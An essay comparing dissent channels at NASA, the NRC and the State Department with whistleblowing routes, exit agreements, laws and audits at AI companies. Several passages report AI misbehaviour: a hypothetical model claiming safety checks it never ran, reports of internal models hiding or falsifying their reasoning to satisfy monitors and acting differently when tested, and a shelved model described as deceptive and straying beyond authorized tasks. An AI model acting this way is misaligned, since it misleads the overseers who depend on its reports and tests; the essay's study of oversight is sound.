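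O'Connor and Scolese thought the risk to the shuttle was unacceptable but the risk to its crew was acceptable, because astronauts in a damaged shuttle could wait on the space station for a rescue. One weakness in that reasoning was that the rescue shuttle would have launched with the same kind of ramps. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, accepted the risk to the vehicle. He wanted to finish the station before the shuttles retired in 2010.

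Officials could agree about the data and still disagree about whether to fly. NASA's engineers had classified a catastrophe as probable over about 100 flights, but NASA planned only about 17 more. If "probable" meant a 50% chance over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7% on a single flight and 11% over 17. A manager considering a single flight might accept the risk, while an engineer considering all 17 might refuse it.

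Discovery flew in July and landed safely. On those assumptions, a safe flight was 99.3% likely even if O'Connor and Scolese were right, so the landing is almost no evidence that they were wrong.

Under the usual procedure, a dissent would have led to another review at a higher level. But Griffin had attended the meeting and formally accepted the risk the day before everyone signed, so an appeal would have gone back to him. O'Connor said he had voted no-go to make sure the question reached the highest level, and in *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* he said he felt his concerns had been heard.

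Griffin's presence saved time, but everyone signed knowing what he wanted. O'Connor and Scolese still refused to concur, which is good evidence that their doubts were sincere. A junior engineer with the same doubts might have found it harder to refuse. The two men's dissent didn't stop the flight or prompt the work on a better ramp, which NASA had already begun. It did ensure that Griffin knew which risk he was taking and had to defend his choice in public, an opportunity the officials who launched Challenger never had.

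### Differing opinions about nuclear safety

At the NRC, a reviewer can file a non-concurrence while a document is still a draft. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, according to an NRC presentation on the two processes.

At the NRC, a small panel examines each differing opinion, and its author can suggest candidates for one of the panel's seats. A senior manager then decides, and the author can appeal. In a 2004 directive, the NRC allowed 120 days for an entire case, with extensions if it was complex. The commissioners can step in when a filing seems to reveal an immediate danger to the public.

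Few people use either process. The NRC's chart of non-concurrences for 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25 a year, and the agency had more than 2,500 employees throughout that period. Staff may settle most disagreements informally, or may not think filing is worth the trouble.

It is hard to count how many cases changed something. During the 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, argued that damaged tubes in reactors' steam generators could fail during an accident in ways that the agency's rules didn't allow for. He waited years for an answer. In 2001 a subcommittee of the NRC's independent safety advisers concluded that the rules could still protect the public, but that some of his concerns needed more work. His case would probably count as a loss in a tally of wins and losses, although he had exposed gaps in what the agency knew.

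The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found few public success stories at any of the six agencies it examined. Many federal employees told POGO that they considered dissent channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. Some said they had experienced retaliation, while others had used a channel without suffering any.

The NRC has had similar concerns about its own dissent program. Its inspector general audited the program in 2000, and the *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002) assessed its effectiveness again. A later internal review collected complaints from staff and recommended changes to address the most common ones. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) discussed a survey of how free employees felt to use the two dissent processes. Such a survey needs to separate employees who have filed from those who haven't. Most employees have never filed, so they can report only what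 they expect would happen. Those who have filed can report what did happen, but if there are only 20 of them, one more report of retaliation raises the share by five percentage points.

Careless handling can also expose an author. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, a critic of the agency admitted posting panel reports from two open cases without knowing whether the authors wanted them public, and apologized in case they hadn't.

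More recently, the NRC revised the program to resolve cases faster, as part of a wider effort to license reactors more efficiently, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*. Faster answers would have helped Hopenfeld. But some disputes take a long time because the evidence needed to settle them doesn't exist yet, and a hurried panel may side with the existing position because it is easiest to defend.

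### Do channels bury dissent?

A dissent channel can make it easier to ignore dissenters. An official who has sent a polite reply can claim to have considered every view, and an employee who has used the channel may feel she has done her duty. An internal channel also keeps the dispute out of public view while the policy continues. The State Department's careers site tells applicants that employees must publicly defend US policy despite personal reservations, and may have to consider resigning if they can't.

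The public record mostly supports this criticism. According to the Congressional Research Service, the messages on East Pakistan, the Iraq war, Syria and the travel ban don't appear to have changed policy. It found one apparent exception, a 1992 message on Bosnia that some people credit with helping bring about the 1995 peace agreement. That message leaked too, so publicity may partly explain any effect it had.

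Berndt and Holzer reply that messages often lead officials to review a policy or change its timing. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and recent messages are still classified, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. But the public record is also biased against the channel. If a message quietly persuades the Secretary, its author has no reason to leak it, so the messages outsiders know about are more likely to have failed.

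Nor did the channel silence everyone who used it. Three diplomats who sent messages opposing the Iraq war also resigned over it.

A rejected dissent can still be useful years later as a record of what people thought before a disaster. Afterward, officials may say that nobody could have foreseen it, and colleagues may remember doubts they never had. The dissent message dated a month before Kabul fell is much better evidence than either kind of recollection. A House committee fought to see it, and in 2023 the State Department let the committee's members read a copy with the names removed.

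Investigators tend to look for the warnings that came true. If diplomats in ten countries each predict a collapse and only one government falls, the diplomat who was right looks prescient and nobody rereads the other nine messages. To judge how good the dissenters' predictions were, someone would have to read all the messages, including the false alarms.

The Congressional Research Service asked whether giving Congress wider access to dissent messages would discourage people from using the channel. Removing names helps, but in a small embassy the subject of a message may identify the sender, since only one person may work on that subject.

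Dissent is more likely to affect a decision when the person deciding receives it with the proposal, before making the decision. The State Department has an ordinary rule for this, separate from the Dissent Channel. When two offices can't agree on a proposal, the office in charge must show the other's dissenting memorandum to the official who will decide. A similar rule in 1986 would have put the engineers' objections in front of the people who decided to launch Challenger.

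## How safety concerns travel inside AI companies

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is trying out a model three weeks before its release. The model's output includes a report that it ran safety checks on some code, but the logs show that it never ran them. The company's official tests haven't caught this. The engineer can raise the problem in several ways, which differ in who learns her name and what she stands to lose.

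| Route | Who learns her name | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | The manager and anyone he tells | A reputation for holding up launches |
| The safety team | Its members, and probably her manager | Her manager's annoyance that she went around him |
| An internal forum | Every colleague who reads it | An argument with senior staff in front of everyone |
| An anonymous line | Nobody, unless the details give her away | Suspicion, if few people could have seen the fault |
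| The board | The directors, and probably the chief executive | The chief executive's trust |
| A regulator | The agency's staff | Her job, if the law doesn't cover her concern |
| The press | The reporter | Dismissal for leaking |
| Resignation | Everyone she works with | Her pay, the shares she hasn't yet earned and her influence |

Her manager is the obvious person to tell first, since he can look at the logs that afternoon. But a warning passed through several people can get lost. If each of four people has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the executive who decides on the release only 41% of the time. It may also get milder. The engineer says that the model made up a safety check, her manager mentions an odd log, and the executive hears that the team has found a few minor bugs.

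Posting about a fault on an internal forum takes more nerve than reporting it privately, but it lets people compare what they have seen. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, and 500 engineers each use the model 200 times. About ten of them will see it, and each may dismiss it as a fluke. If one of them posts about it, the other nine can reply, whereas if all ten report it privately, only the person who reads the reports can notice the pattern.

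### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Staff can take either to the compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI opened in April 2024. OpenAI promises that it can't use the line's technical records to identify anyone, and compliance staff can use the line to ask an anonymous reporter questions. But an engineer's description of a fault could still reveal who she is.

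The compliance team discusses a safety concern with specialists to find out whether "the right decision makers" are acting on enough information. The team doesn't have to decide whether the engineer is right about the model. It may conclude that suitable people have already considered the matter, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, to an internal group that advises on safety, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI doesn't promise that the engineer's objection will reach the board. Its policy also doesn't require anyone to attach her objection to the release proposal, whereas the State Department's rule on dissenting memoranda would.

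OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns also has no deadlines of its own. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over, which may be weeks after the model has gone on sale.

OpenAI forbids retaliation and defines it broadly enough to include deliberately isolating someone. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an engineer who gets a poor review after raising a concern would have to show that her manager wrote it to punish her.

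Retaliation can be very hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. Colleagues who suspect retaliation will be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI's account is true.

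Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main channels for staff to raise concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for general concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous line for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models. Reports on the anonymous line go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose judgment also counted most in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

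The anonymous line is more useful to an engineer who thinks the company has broken its safety rules than to one who thinks it is following rules that are too weak. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, points out that Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has other policies for other kinds of wrongdoing but hadn't published them when AIWI wrote.

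At Google DeepMind, a governance body must approve a written safety case before a model's wide release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the company's rules. The current version of those rules is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Outsiders know much less about how an engineer who disagrees with a safety case could be heard. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own and relied on Google's general code of conduct.

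### How good the routes are, and who knows about them

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records what AI companies said about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had a public policy, Anthropic and xAI said theirs were private, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic published its policy on safety violations soon afterwards. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still hadn't published theirs by late January 2026.

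AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. It found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent OpenAI on the previous one. Employees still couldn't appeal an outcome they disagreed with or take it directly to the board's safety committee. AIWI also couldn't tell how independent the compliance team was of executives.

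These ratings assess companies' written policies, and a company with a good policy may still ignore every report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the idea of publishing figures on how often staff use the channels. Such figures would help, but a rise from five reports a year to fifty could mean either that the company had become more dangerous or that staff had begun to trust the channels. Publishing how many reports changed a decision would be more informative.

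AIWI cites research finding that people who report internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees probably try internal channels first, so this figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier. If 95% of whistleblowers begin inside the company and 90% of retaliation cases involve them, reporting internally carries a little under half the risk of going straight outside.

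*Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews in which many employees of leading AI companies didn't know, understand or trust their internal reporting systems. The interviews can't show how common this is, because people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk.

AIWI and Coventry University are running an anonymous survey that asks staff at six leading companies what stops them from speaking up and how their employers handle concerns. Instead of asking for proof of employment, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. A cautious employee who reads both statements may not take part.

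*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

The 82% covers concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so it would include someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass. "AI workers" may also include many people far from the leading laboratories. In the same survey, 72% said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities, whereas about 4% of staff at three leading companies signed the milder letter of July 2026. The two groups differ, and many employees may never have seen the letter, but people also find it much easier to tell a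 pollster they would support something than to sign it.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study in which researchers found that engineers recognized ethical risks but workplace culture kept them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the finding.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In early 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Vox, which broke the story that May, reported that signers weren't allowed to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

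Because the agreements were secret, former employees' silence was misleading. Suppose 20 people leave a company, 12 of them because they are worried about its safety, and 11 of those 12 sign an agreement not to criticize it. Current employees then hear one former colleague complain and 19 say nothing. If they don't know about the agreement, they may conclude that few others share the critic's worries, and keep their own to themselves.

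OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. In June 2024 Platformer reported that the company was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements. Kokotajlo and twelve others signed the right-to-warn letter that month. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

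In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized employees for raising concerns with federal regulators and had made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone from talking to regulators, Transformer reported. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October.

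Withdrawing the agreements freed former employees but did less for current ones. Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. An employee who expects to earn another $1 million in shares over the next year has a strong motive to delay an argument until she gets them.

### When the worried people leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He noticed that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses the people who would have complained the loudest when it needs their criticism.

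Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees think it is taking too much risk. Twenty of those 40 resign, and only four of their 20 replacements are worried. The share of worried employees has fallen from 40% to 24% without anyone changing their mind. Honest, anonymous surveys taken before and after would make it look as though the staff had become more confident in the company.

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that departures that year had cut the number to about 16. He had left too, and he couldn't know why each of the others did. Researchers in this field get many job offers, so it would be useful to compare these departures with those from other teams in the same months. If a third of the people on those teams had also left, worry about safety would explain little of the drop.

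Some people do give their reasons. When David Robinson quit OpenAI in October 2026, he said the company wasn't showing "the level of care" that AI needs, according to the news item *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026). A resignation like this is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a popular letter because the person gives up a job, though it is weaker evidence if a rival company has already offered them a better one.

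Safety staff who move to a rival also affect comparisons between the two companies. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, for example, had both left OpenAI and were working at Anthropic by July 2026. If many others did the same, that could partly explain why a larger share of staff signed the letter that month at Anthropic than at OpenAI, even if working at Anthropic didn't make anyone more worried.

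Hirschman also explained why some critics stay. Someone who stops buying a bad brand of toothpaste is no longer affected by it, but someone who quits a company because its AI might cause a disaster could still suffer from the disaster. She may reasonably think she can do more good inside. But staying can look like approval, and each year she has to decide whether she is still influencing the company or only collecting her shares.

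### What the law protects

An employee who takes a concern outside the company depends on whistleblower law, which varies by place. The main laws and proposals differ in who can use them and how serious a danger must be to qualify.

| Law | Who it covers | Which concerns count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks | Breaches of the law, or a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
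| New York's general labor law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU AI Act, through the EU's whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the Act | Protection due to start in August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees of AI companies | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Proposed in May 2025; not passed by August 2026 |

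New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to plan for severe risks and report serious incidents, is due to take effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York rely on the state's labor law for whistleblower protection.

Suppose the engineer thinks that fabricated safety checks could let a fault into hospital software and injure 30 patients. That is below the threshold in California's SB 53, which may not cover her at all if assessing risk isn't part of her job. The New York law and the federal proposal would both suit her better because they require a substantial and specific danger but no minimum number of victims.

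Sayidali and colleagues use the break-in at Hugging Face to show the gap in current law. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them, because they might not have been able to name a law the company was breaking. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. Koch, one of the article's three authors, leads AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

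Drew suggests in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that steps like OpenAI's could push other companies to follow. SB 53 also regulates what happens inside a company, and AIWI lists several of its requirements that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention, such as monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things in practice. The quarterly reports matter most for the engineer because they would give directors a regular chance to learn of concerns that managers had settled without them.

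AIWI notes that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank financial reform law protects employees who report securities violations from retaliation only if they have told the SEC. An employee who follows her company's advice to raise problems internally first may therefore be less protected than one who goes straight to the SEC.

Going to the press is riskier still. OpenAI allows staff to contact government authorities without telling the company, but it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. EU law can protect public disclosure in a few situations, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

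In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates took the risk of speaking anonymously to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought companies should stop training new models altogether, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Two dozen sources can't establish how many employees agree, but they show that some staff had fears they weren't willing to express publicly under their own names.

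### Evidence that nobody has to volunteer

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

A test can reveal a problem with a model even if everyone who works on the model is afraid to criticize it. It can also catch faults that one person would almost certainly miss. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, an engineer who uses the model 200 times has a 2% chance of seeing it, while a test that reproduces the right conditions 30,000 times has a 95% chance.

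People still have to choose the tests, set the pass mark and report the score. Setting the standard before seeing the results makes it harder to explain away a bad score. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability, so Anthropic had to rely on a survey of staff. OpenAI's decision shows that a failed test can stop a release, but not whether an engineer's objection could have stopped the same model if it had passed.

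Staff can notice problems that tests miss, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass all 30,000 runs, but an engineer might still catch it inventing a safety check during ordinary work.

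Employees also know how the company applies its own rules, including whether testers got four weeks or four days and whether someone changed the pass mark after a poor result. They can see how the company uses a model before outsiders know it exists. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Testing the version customers will get can't reveal whether the internal version lacks safeguards.

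Holding back a release doesn't settle every concern. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. If a company's reporting routes lead only to the people who approve releases, an engineer worried about a model her colleagues already use every day may have nobody to tell who can act on it.

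Outside auditors could find some of what employees are reluctant to report. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed that each will have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review the company's compliance by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, under an accord the companies reached with the White House in September. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

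An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it, and may see only the documents that managers provide. But if the auditor interviewed all 20 people who had tested a model, one by one, and asked each the same questions, the engineer wouldn't have to decide whether to come forward. Managers would see her name among 20 on the interview list. If the auditor reported the answers without names, the board could learn about the invented safety check before the release.
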